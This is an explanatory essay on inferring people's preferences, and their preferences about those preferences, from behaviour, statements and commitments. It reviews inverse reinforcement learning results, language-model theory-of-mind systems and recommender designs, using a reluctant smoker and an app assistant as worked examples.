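The proof that any reward fits any behaviour is sound, but the claim about short, useless explanations depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. One piece of evidence they give is that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't help.

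Behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants, even for an observer who knows the person's behaviour and surroundings perfectly. Real observers know much less, so their task is harder.

### What an observer can recover by assuming a planner

Observers can infer much more about what a person wants if they already know how she plans, but knowing that she follows the softmax rule isn't enough. Suppose she faces three situations with two possible acts in each. Her behaviour gives observers only three numbers, one for how often she picks a given act in each situation. By the count in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of results from economics and computer science, her preferences, impatience and beliefs about what each act leads to involve 22 unknown numbers.

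*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if the observer also knows her beliefs and her impatience, her behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". This works like a bonus that someone receives on entering a situation and pays back on leaving it. In an invented example that leaves out discounting, two women go out onto their balconies to smoke.

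| | Pushing the door to go out | Smoking | Going back in without smoking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes cigarettes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Likes pushing the door | 2 | 1 | −2 |

One woman likes cigarettes and another likes pushing the door. Both value going out to smoke at 3 in total and going out and straight back in at 0, so they make the same choices. If the door jams, the first woman will soon leave it alone, but the second will keep pushing because she still values that at 2. Pushing a door is an unusual thing to enjoy, but nothing the second woman did before the door jammed rules it out.

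Observers can learn more by watching someone in changed surroundings. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to recover the reward, up to a constant, if the results of acts differ sufficiently between the two. Observers can also assume the value of one act in each situation. In a study of people reading serial fiction, the researchers assumed that a reader who gives up gets nothing more from the story. In a study of tennis players, researchers instead assumed that the players want to win and inferred what they believed about their serves. If such an assumption is wrong, the estimates can be wrong even when they fit the behaviour perfectly.

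All these results assume that the observer knows the planner, meaning how a person chooses actions based on what she wants. If the observer doesn't know this, watching her in new surroundings may not help. A woman who wants to smoke and picks her best option will act the same as a woman who wants to abstain and picks her worst, whether or not the door jams.

### The smoker who locks up her cigarettes

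Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what someone wants, but its argument extends easily to what she wants to want. If R is her desires and M is what she thinks of them, a planner p turns both into her behaviour, p(R, M). For any M, there is a planner that ignores M and produces the same behaviour, so we can't infer M from her behaviour alone.

Suppose a smoker pays a monthly fee for a box with a time lock and keeps her cigarettes in it. She may reject her craving. She may not mind it but want to please her husband, who hates the smell. Or she may just want to spend less on cigarettes. If only one of these is true and she acts sensibly on it, two further observations are enough to find out which.

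| Why she pays for the box | Her husband goes abroad for six months | A friend keeps her supplied with free cigarettes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She rejects her craving | Keeps paying | Keeps paying |
| She wants to please her husband | Stops | Keeps paying |
| She wants to save money | Keeps paying | Stops |

The observer can distinguish the wish to please her husband from the other two motives by seeing what she does when he is away, and the wish to save money by seeing what she does when cigarettes are free. If she keeps paying in both cases, she may still want only healthy lungs. The observer could then check whether she would pay extra for the course that removes the craving.

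Some pairs can't be separated like this. Suppose her husband is dead, but she is certain that he sees everything she does and wants her to be free of the craving. She likes the craving and would keep it if she thought he wasn't watching, but she never thinks that. So she pays for the box, signs up for the course, and tells anyone who asks that she hates wanting to smoke. If nothing can shake her belief, she will behave in every situation just as a woman who rejected her craving would. The test with free cigarettes also fails if a thrifty smoker is certain that she will somehow end up paying for them.

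Anyone's behaviour can fit different preferences if we allow strange enough assumptions about how they plan. A woman who welcomes her craving but always acts against her second-order preferences might pay for the box and the course, just as a woman who wants to be rid of her craving might. Few people would take that explanation seriously, because we usually assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. But that assumption can also mislead us. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is very bad at getting what he wants to want, so an observer who relied on it would take him for a willing addict.

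An observer therefore needs a separate assumption about how second-order preferences affect behaviour. The earlier calculation about smokers who hand their cigarettes to a friend relied on such an assumption, because measuring how often willing and unwilling smokers do this would require another way to tell them apart.

### Building in assumptions about how people reason

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, cover which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

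One reply to the theorem is to write such assumptions into a model. Evans and colleagues did this in the donut shop example and tested their model against onlookers' judgements. But such a model can only detect the biases its designers included. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who can explain mistakes only by steep discounting of the future might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night.

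Theorists have worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an observer who uses the softmax rule can be wrong about α, but nothing else, and still rank courses of action correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this analysis. These results are about getting the ranking exactly right, so they don't contradict the earlier finding that overlooking a mild bias does limited harm.

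A bias can help an observer who knows about it infer what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards near it, and so reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one is larger.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how a person plans, assuming that she plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption doesn't rule out a person who seeks the worst outcome, so they also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wanted in some of the tasks. They tested the method on simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. Learning how an agent plans could give better results than assuming the wrong kind of planning. But the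 neural network they used planned so inexactly that the method lost more accuracy than it gained, even when the researchers supplied some of the rewards. To use the method for second-order preferences, an observer would already need to know what the person wanted to want in some cases.

### Using people as the standard

Engineers could instead adjust a model until it agrees with human judges about what people want. In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong argues that people interpret one another in broadly the same way, and that these interpretations tend to match how people interpret themselves. An "error" about someone's goals is then a departure from that shared standard. Some uncertainty will always remain, because people don't agree completely.

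This approach assumes that the shared standard is worth copying. The experiments on food trucks and sweets tested one part of that standard, showing that models can reproduce people's average judgements of first-order preferences. We have less reason to trust the standard for second-order preferences, because people tend to read their own values into another person's "true self". Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the standard varies. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values.

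### Listening to her and looking inside her head

Asking the smoker doesn't avoid the theorem, because speaking is also behaviour. "I hate wanting this" could come from a planner that tells the truth or from one that says whatever pleases the listener. In a discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah points out that trusting people's accounts of how they want their lives to go assumes that they may be wrong in anything else they do, but not in these accounts. Shah thinks this is better than most assumptions about people's mistakes, though it could still be false. The studies that compared statements with choices tested this assumption only for first-order preferences, with mixed results.

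The theorem covers only what a person does, not how she comes to do it, so it does not apply to evidence from the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing as though he holds them. She calls, so they will compare hands. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence shows that he has them.

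An observer could tell what she wants from the steps of her decision. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half. If she wants Bob, she estimates that chance from his manner and calls when it is below a half. But the observer would have to know which part of the process represents the cards and which represents Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann's example uses two short imaginary programs with labelled parts, whereas a brain has no labels. A researcher looking for the brain activity that goes with rejecting a craving would probably begin by asking smokers which cravings they reject, and so would again be relying on their word.

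### Partial preferences and meta-preferences

Armstrong has since developed a research programme that defines preferences by what goes on in people's minds. It starts from partial preferences, which are someone's mental comparisons of two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Each is weighted by how strongly she feels about it. To find them, a questioner would ask brief hypothetical questions, because a long conversation might create new preferences.

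The procedure groups similar partial preferences, extends them to new situations and adds them up by weight. Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. Suppose a smoker's craving has a weight of 6 and her wish for healthy lungs has a weight of 4. Strong rejection of the craving might halve its weight to 3, which is less than the weight of her wish for healthy lungs, while mild regret might lower it only to 5.4, which is still more.

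Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a choice that the facts don't force. The programme also assumes that someone can work out what a thought refers to, and that meta-preferences form an order in which each is only about those below it. One critic values happy experiences but has no idea how to extend that preference to every physical system that might have a mind, and doubts that standard machine learning could do it. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences. The exercise suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences, but it didn't test the procedure on people.

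### Modelling people as they wish to be modelled

Another proposal lets a person's own wishes influence how others interpret her. An AI system would start with a huge number of models of the smoker, each predicting her behaviour and attributing some values to her. It would score them by rules based on criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and fit with examples that people have labelled as good. The best models might indicate that she wants her smoking explained as an addiction and not as something she values. The system would then adjust its scoring rules slightly to respect that wish, score the models again, and repeat.

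This assumes that the original rules can detect her wish. If they treat her complaints about smoking as noise, the system will conclude that she is content to be a smoker, and further rounds won't correct the mistake. Nobody has tested the idea, which is still a sketch and assumes unlimited computing power. A test would also need a correct answer to compare the results with, and on this approach there may be no fact about what she really wants beyond the best available model of her.

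## Building the inference into an artificial agent

Because there is no settled account of what people really want, engineers have to choose assumptions, write them down where others can question them, and check the results against what people say about themselves.

Suppose an engineer is building a shopping assistant that reorders whatever a household runs out of, and one customer's list includes cigarettes. The engineer would like the assistant to estimate whether the customer is a contented smoker or a reluctant one who wishes she didn't want cigarettes. Deciding what to do with the estimate is a separate problem.

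No published system appears to infer second-order preferences from end to end, but researchers have published most of the parts. The design below combines those parts, and nobody seems to have tested the combination.

### What the agent has to estimate

The agent starts with four unknowns.

| Symbol | What it stands for | For the smoker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u | First-order preferences | How much she values cigarettes, money and healthy lungs when nothing is tempting her |
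| m | Second-order preference | How much she would give for her craving to lose its hold, or a negative number if she would rather keep it |
| v | Strength of temptation | How strongly a cigarette within reach pulls at her |
| b | Beliefs | What she thinks smoking does to her, whether she thinks a lock would work, and what she thinks her listener wants to hear |

It has to estimate them together because different combinations can produce the same behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* points out that an action's value can change with assumptions about what will follow, even if preferences stay fixed. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together in their donut-shop model, but it had no equivalent of m.

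The agent also needs a likelihood for each kind of evidence. For choices, it can use the softmax rule with temptation added:

P(choice) ∝ exp(α × (expected u + v))

The expected value depends on the smoker's beliefs, not the agent's, so if she thinks cigarettes are harmless, she doesn't count the harm. By leaving out m, the formula assumes that what she thinks of her craving doesn't directly affect whether she smokes. Once the agent knows u, v and b, it therefore can't learn anything more about m by watching her smoke.

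Choices that unfold over time need a fuller model. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, combines a fast, automatic system 1 with a slower, deliberate system 2, each with its own rewards. A person picks the action a with the highest value of

r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(system 1's favourite) − r₁(a))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, and ψ is the cost of self-control. In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut, worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and a kale smoothie, worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. The donut's total is −1 and the smoothie's is 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

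If the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, both systems discount the rewards, and system 1 discounts them more. Suppose system 1 counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value and system 2 at nine-tenths. The dieter will then choose the smoothie if ψ is at most 3.6. Someone with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a donut today but orders the smoothie for tomorrow. Peysakhovich extends this to long sequences of decisions and shows how to estimate both systems' rewards from behaviour.

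For commitments, the agent can apply the softmax rule to the value of each option k, such as buying a lockable box or doing nothing:

value of k = W(k) + m × D(k) − price

W(k) is the value of the menu that k leaves her with, calculated from u and v. It covers ordinary reasons for the purchase, such as saving money or avoiding the strain of resisting. D(k) is how far she expects k to achieve her goal for the craving. The box may be enough if she wants to avoid giving in to the craving, but only something like the course will work if she wants to be rid of it.

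For statements, the agent can assume that people like to tell the truth and also like approval:

P(statement) ∝ exp(α × (truthfulness + h × expected approval))

Truthfulness depends on m, expected approval depends on what the speaker believes about her listener, and h is how much she cares about approval. When h is very high, contented and reluctant smokers say the same thing, so the statement is no longer evidence of which kind of smoker she is.

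The agent then multiplies everything together:

P(u, m, v, b | evidence) ∝ P(u, m, v, b) × P(choices | u, v, b) × P(commitments | u, m, v, b) × P(statements | m, b)

The agent calculates the probability of a particular m by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the combinations that contain it. An engineer could add terms for emotions and hesitation.

The agent should also allow m to change. Franklin and colleagues note that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and how someone presents the issue. They add that a desire to be consistent is itself a higher-order preference. An agent that averaged a smoker's Sunday-night and Monday-morning attitudes into one value would assume that she wants them to agree.

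### A contented smoker or a reluctant one

A simpler version, with invented numbers in place of the full formulas, shows how the evidence adds up. Suppose the customer is equally likely to be a contented or a reluctant smoker, and both kinds smoke every day. The probability that she would pay to lock up her cigarettes is 0.05 if she is contented and 0.6 if she is reluctant. The probability that she would say "I want to quit" is 0.3 if she is contented and 0.9 if she is reluctant.

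| What the agent learns | Product if reluctant | Product if contented | Probability that she is reluctant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She smokes daily | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| She also says she wants to quit | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 75% |
| She also pays for the box, but the agent hears no statement | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 92% |
| She does both | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0075 | 97% |
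| She says it but doesn't pay | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.1425 | 56% |

Buying the box accounts for most of the increase in probability because few contented smokers would buy one. If everyone would say "I want to quit" whatever they thought, the statement would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 92% for a smoker who did both.

The calculation assumes that the box and the statement are independent once the agent knows which kind of smoker she is, but often they won't be. A contented smoker who buys the box to please her husband will probably also tell him that she wants to quit. If every contented smoker who bought the box said this, and 90% of reluctant buyers did, the probability would again be about 92%. An agent that multiplied the original numbers would be overconfident, and more so with each further thing she did to please her husband. The full design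 can avoid this by including the husband's wishes in b, since they would then explain both the box and the statement.

### When to ask

Asking people what they want can save the agent a lot of guesswork, but people get tired of questions. A sensible rule is to ask when the answer is likely to improve what the agent does enough to justify bothering the person.

Suppose that treating a reluctant smoker as contented, or the reverse, does 10 units of harm. If the agent knows only that she smokes, it has a 50% chance of guessing wrong, so the expected harm is 5. Suppose it instead asks whether she wants to quit, and she answers with the same probabilities as before. She has a 60% chance of saying yes, which would leave a 25% chance of error, and a 40% chance of saying no, which would leave a 12.5% chance. The expected harm falls to 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 2, so the question is worth asking if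 it bothers her by less than 3 units.

If she has already bought the box, the same question is useless because the agent would treat her as reluctant whatever she answered. A yes would raise the probability that she is reluctant from 92% to 97%, and a no would lower it to 63%. The agent would do better to ask a question whose answer could change how it treats her, such as whether she bought the box for somebody else.

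*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to lead people through a conversation about what they value, on the grounds that people often form preferences by reflecting and don't have them ready to report. This method suits second-order preferences, which a person may never have put into words. But a long conversation may create the preference it is meant to find, which is why Armstrong's procedure uses brief questions.

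### Language models that supply the hypotheses

The smoker calculation compares two hypotheses that somebody chose in advance, but a household assistant would meet thousands of situations that no engineer had listed. Researchers have therefore begun to combine inverse planning with large language models, which can suggest explanations for almost anything.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system called LAIP. A language model first lists possible preferences, then estimates at each step how likely a person with each preference would be to take each available action. Ordinary software then applies Bayes' rule to those estimates.

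The researchers tested LAIP on a variation of the food-truck scenario, in which someone walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to a Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The sensible conclusion is that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Using GPT-4o and a list of 20 hypotheses, LAIP gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 11.9% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, and 1.2% when they asked for the answer directly. When the person walked away from the Japanese restaurant even though it was open, LAIP gave the same ranking only 0.3%.

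Two other prompting methods raised the estimated probability that the person liked Chinese food best, apparently because the walk ended at the Chinese food. An assistant that reasoned this way would conclude that a smoker who has a cigarette every night is getting what she wants.

In a second study, the researchers compared seven language models with an exact calculation on ten routes. LAIP's estimates correlated significantly with the exact ones for all seven models, with the highest correlation, 0.94, for GPT-4o. None of the simpler prompting methods produced a significant correlation for any model. Having ordinary software do the arithmetic helped some of the weaker models most.

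Gelpí and colleagues also tried a more open-ended case, in which a woman planning a colleague's birthday dinner has seen the colleague choose food four times. Three times the colleague ate something plain because of illness or because little else was available, and once she chose Thai food. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37% to the two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, Thai and Indian food. Direct prompting gave those two 5% and hypotheses about plain or comforting food 62%. This is a single invented story, but the same reasoning would stop an assistant from taking a hospital patient's week without cigarettes as a sign that she wanted to quit.

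LAIP with GPT-4 correctly answered 67.5% of 300 harder questions about what someone searching a flat is looking for, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. LAIP did worst when the searcher had a false belief, answering 46.6% correctly, while people answered 76.7% correctly.

LAIP's designers decided that it should infer preferences. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, built a system that also decides which mental states to consider. Given a story and a question, a language model proposes the smallest set of variables that might answer it, suggests a few values for each, discards the implausible ones, and estimates the probabilities that link them. AutoToM then scores the result:

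score = −(uncertainty about the answer) − (cost of the variables used)

The system measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. If the score falls below a threshold, the system adds another variable or looks further back in the story.

In one example, a florist called Kavya is arranging roses without knowing that a monkey has nibbled them, and the system has to infer whether she believes they are fresh. At first it considers only what she might have seen and believed, and gives each answer a 50% chance. With an entropy of 0.693 and a cost of 0.04, the score is −0.733, which is below the threshold of −0.693, so the system adds her goal and her actions. She is putting the roses in a customer's bouquet, which she would be unlikely to do if she thought they were damaged.

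The table shows the percentage of questions that each method answered correctly. All four use GPT-4o.

| Method | Average of five tests | Goals and beliefs of someone in a flat | Beliefs about other people's beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 63.4 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o prompted to take the character's perspective | 65.4 | 51.0 | 71.0 |
| AutoToM | 80.9 | 75.5 | 72.5 |
| AutoToM with variables that the researchers chose | 82.7 | 79.8 | 74.0 |

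The system scored less than two percentage points lower on average when it chose its own variables. But it can choose only from goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people's minds. Its higher-order variables are chains of beliefs about beliefs and don't include second-order preferences, so an engineer would have to add m to the list.

AutoToM's threshold is also the nearest published equivalent to a rule for when to ask, although the system responds to uncertainty with more computation instead of a question. The threshold doesn't depend on what is at stake. At the florist's threshold and with a cost of 0.04, the system would accept an answer to a two-way question at a probability of about 64%. That is fine for a quiz but too low for deciding whether someone wants help with an addiction.

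### Inferring values from other values

LAIP and AutoToM start from behaviour. People can also infer what someone values from her other values, even if she has never had a chance to show it in her behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that we can be confident Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. Hardly anyone has seen how he behaves around scorpions, but we can infer this because he presumably values his health.

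De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for such inferences. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact is the difference that o makes, according to the person's own beliefs:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

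The first bracket is what she expects with regard to x if o happens, and the second is what she expects if it doesn't. In a fuller version, these probabilities describe what she thinks o would cause, so that things that merely tend to accompany o don't count as its effects.

The main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose getting flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks her risk of flu is 5% with the vaccine and 20% without. Her expected value is then −0.5 with the vaccine and −2 without, so being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her, apart from any dislike of needles. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

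The inference also works in reverse. An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that standard inverse reinforcement learning can miss this second step. An observer using it may conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, which gives no reason to expect her to wash her hands.

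The formula can also give a value to losing a craving, since that is an outcome, though De Font-Reaulx doesn't apply it to second-order preferences. Suppose the smoker values healthy lungs in old age at 10 more than damaged ones. She thinks her chance of having them would be 80% if she lost her craving and 50% if she kept it, so the improved chance is worth 3 to her. She would also lose a pleasure that she values at 2, so losing the craving is worth 1 overall, and she would probably like to be rid of it. If she thought losing it would raise her chance of healthy lungs by only five percentage points, the total would be −1.5, and she would probably rather keep it.

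An agent could use this to set its prior for m before she has said or done anything about her craving. It should treat the result only as a prior, because the formula can't predict r(o), which here is how she feels about having the craving, apart from what it leads to. She may also never have connected her beliefs about her lungs with her feelings about cigarettes. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. To use them, an agent would need to know a good deal about what each person thinks causes what.

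### Training a model to read between the lines

A third approach trains a language model to infer unstated preferences without explicit probabilities. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who doesn't want to share her real-time location but wants to keep her family informed. A service that sends them a pin whenever she arrives somewhere literally complies with her request, but it also builds up a record of her movements, which she probably wouldn't want either.

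The researchers created 3,000 situations like this. A language model, playing several kinds of expert, wrote chains of reasoning about each one, and another model criticised and scored every step. The researchers used the criticisms to train a reward model, which helped train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give better answers.

On the main accuracy measure for the paper's own test, the untrained model scored 23.0%. It scored 59.7% when told to think step by step, 83.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new examples, and 84.7% after the full method. The examples seem to matter much more than the full method's more elaborate training. When people rated conversations on a separate dataset, the full method averaged 3.92 out of 5 and the step-by-step prompt averaged 3.72.

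Because a language model wrote the criticisms, the trained model learns another model's guesses about people's deeper wants. Li and colleagues suggest that reluctance to share a location may reflect a deeper wish for autonomy and control over one's own story, but the user may just want to save her phone's battery. Bayesian systems can also infer the wrong motive, but they list the possible motives and their probabilities, so someone can see which ones are missing.

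### How far to trust a language model's theory of mind

All these systems depend on language models' judgements about people, and studies from 2026 disagree about how good those judgements are.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave psychological tests to several models, including GPT-5 and Claude. Almost all of them passed the classic false-belief test, in which a character looks for an object where she left it because she didn't see someone move it. The researchers also wrote new versions with small changes that should alter the answer. Models that reasoned at length before answering did better on these than Claude with its reasoning switched off. Without reasoning, Claude once concluded that a man who had just put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe it contained shoes.

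Nearly every model failed on two kinds of change. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a classic false-belief test and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because the flower is in plain view on the suitcase. They suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. An assistant could make a similar mistake if it took a smoker buying a lockable box for a familiar story about quitting and overlooked the toddler who had just learned to open drawers.

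Results from games are more favourable. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared language models with 251 people in two games against computer opponents that tried to anticipate their moves. In the first, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game. In the second, rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people, and it did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. Less capable models earned much less than people in the work game, but telling them to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own always helped.

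Winning a game doesn't prove that a model has worked out what its opponent believes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested whether models could infer this in a hide-and-seek game against programs whose beliefs the researchers could look up. When GPT-5.4 had to infer an opponent's beliefs from earlier rounds, its estimates were less accurate than answering 50% every time. When given the correct beliefs, it chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. That comparison covers only 54 decisions in a game with two possible moves, but the difference is large.

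These findings support a division of labour like LAIP's, in which a language model generates the possibilities and uses the conclusions, while a separate calculation does the inference. But the calculation still relies on the model's estimates of how people would behave, and none of these studies tested how accurate those estimates are for second-order preferences. Companies have since released stronger models, so some of the failures may no longer occur.

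### The closest thing to a complete system

Recommender systems come nearest to the whole design, because they have records of both what people choose and what they say about it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. Enrichment, u, is what the user gets out of it, and temptation, v, is its immediate appeal. Both affect what she watches and how she rates it afterwards:

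choice score = λ_C × u + (1 − λ_C) × v

rating score = λ_F × u + (1 − λ_F) × v

The key assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. For example, λ_C might be 0.3 and λ_F might be 0.8.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Prank video | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

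The user watches the prank video but would rate the documentary higher. If a system knows both weights and both scores, it can calculate each item's enrichment and temptation. Real ratings and choices give only rough information about the scores, so the researchers estimate the values statistically.

The model also includes whatever else the user could be doing. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. If a system recommended only enriching films, users would often choose something more tempting elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues therefore aim to maximise the enrichment of what people actually watch. In simulations and on a public dataset of film ratings, their method did better than systems that did not model temptation.

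The model still doesn't infer second-order preferences. Anwar and colleagues deliberately leave open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefits or something else. If someone gave five stars to a guilty pleasure she wished she didn't enjoy, the model would record high enrichment but not her wish.

Other systems let people state such wishes. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) takes requests in ordinary language, uses a language model to predict how the user would judge each item given those requests, and combines the predictions with the usual data on what she watches. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied than with traditional controls. A user could presumably type "I watch too many prank videos and wish I didn't enjoy them", but the system would treat this as an instruction about videos, not as evidence about her. *Constructive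 Alignment* (2026) formally treats meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while trying to improve someone's well-being. This is a proposal for how to use meta-preferences once an agent has them.

### How the design could fail

The most worrying failure is that the agent might assume everyone endorses what its designer approves of. Suppose the designer thinks 95% of smokers are reluctant. A customer smokes contentedly, never buys a lockable box, and doesn't say she wants to quit when asked. The agent would put the probability that she is reluctant at 6% with even priors, but at 53% with the designer's prior.

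More evidence can correct a bad prior but not a bad likelihood. If the designer also believes that reluctant smokers deny wanting to quit just as often as contented ones, the smoker's answer doesn't change the probability, which stays at 89% however often she repeats it.

Language models could introduce this bias without anyone intending it. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a model may suggest stereotyped hypotheses about people, which the calculation would then reinforce. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should simulate her with its own thinking process, as children seem to do with other people, and keep updating its model of her from experience. The updating is essential because a language model's own responses partly reflect what its developers rewarded. Engineers could check for the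 bias by testing the agent on people with unfashionable second-order preferences, such as someone who wishes she cared less about exercise.

The agent may also have the wrong model of people's biases. Peysakhovich's dieter with a ψ of 3, for example, eats the donut and gets a total of −1. An agent that assumed people choose what is best for them would conclude that the dieter prefers donuts and would keep them in stock. Without donuts in stock, the dieter would have the smoothie with nothing to resist, for a total of 1. Peysakhovich shows more generally that an agent with the wrong model can recommend changes that make people worse off.

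Peysakhovich's own model could do harm in other cases, because it counts system 2's reward as the person's true interest. That is a reasonable guess about the dieter, but if someone's deliberate side is harshly perfectionist and she would love to be rid of it, an agent with this model would help that side. Estimating m separately is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the agent has evidence about m that doesn't come from the same assumption.

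The last problem is the amount of computation. In the birthday example, LAIP had 20 hypotheses, six possible actions and four meals, which makes 480 probabilities for a single unknown. With four unknowns and 20 possible values for each, there would be 160,000 combinations to score for every new piece of evidence. AutoToM reduces the work by discarding unlikely hypotheses early. Without this step, AutoToM was about as accurate but used 53% more tokens, the units of text that language models process.

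Discarding unlikely hypotheses is riskier with second-order preferences than with quiz questions, because some of them describe people who don't feel as the designer expects. If the software deletes the hypothesis "contented smoker" on the first day to save money, the customer's later behavior can't restore it unless the software also generates new hypotheses from time to time.

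## Which of a person's preferences an artificial agent should act on

An agent that correctly estimated someone's second-order preferences would still have to decide what to do about them. Suppose Nina has an assistant on her phone that can open, delay or block her apps. On Sunday she tells it that she spends too long scrolling through short videos and wishes they didn't appeal to her so much. At eleven on Tuesday night she asks it to open the video feed.

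### Four things the agent could do

The agent could act on what she wants now and open the feed. That follows her only current instruction, and it would be right if she didn't mean what she said on Sunday. But if the agent does this every night, it will keep helping her do what she wishes she didn't want to do, while recording her as a satisfied user.

The agent could serve the want she endorses and keep the feed closed. She may be grateful on Wednesday morning if it has understood her, but otherwise it has locked an adult out of her own phone. It could also be right about her general attitude but wrong about tonight, when her sister has just posted a video of the new baby.

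The agent could ask Nina what she wants, but the timing matters. At eleven at night she will answer while the craving is strong. On Sunday she would answer without the craving, but people don't always endorse the choices they make when they feel no temptation, as with the woman who wished she didn't get so keen on self-improvement on Sunday nights. The agent could ask Nina which answer to follow when they differ, but if it asks every night, she will soon dismiss the question without reading it.

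Finally, it could keep both options open, for example by making her wait a minute before the feed opens, or by showing her only videos from people she knows. She can still scroll, but stopping is easier. But Nina may find it a strain to have the feed a minute away, like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, who would pay to have the cake taken off the menu.

These invented numbers show how much harm each response does, depending on what she thinks of her craving.

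| Nina's attitude | Open at once | Open after a delay | Block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content to scroll | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Wishes she didn't want to | 4 | 2 | 0 |

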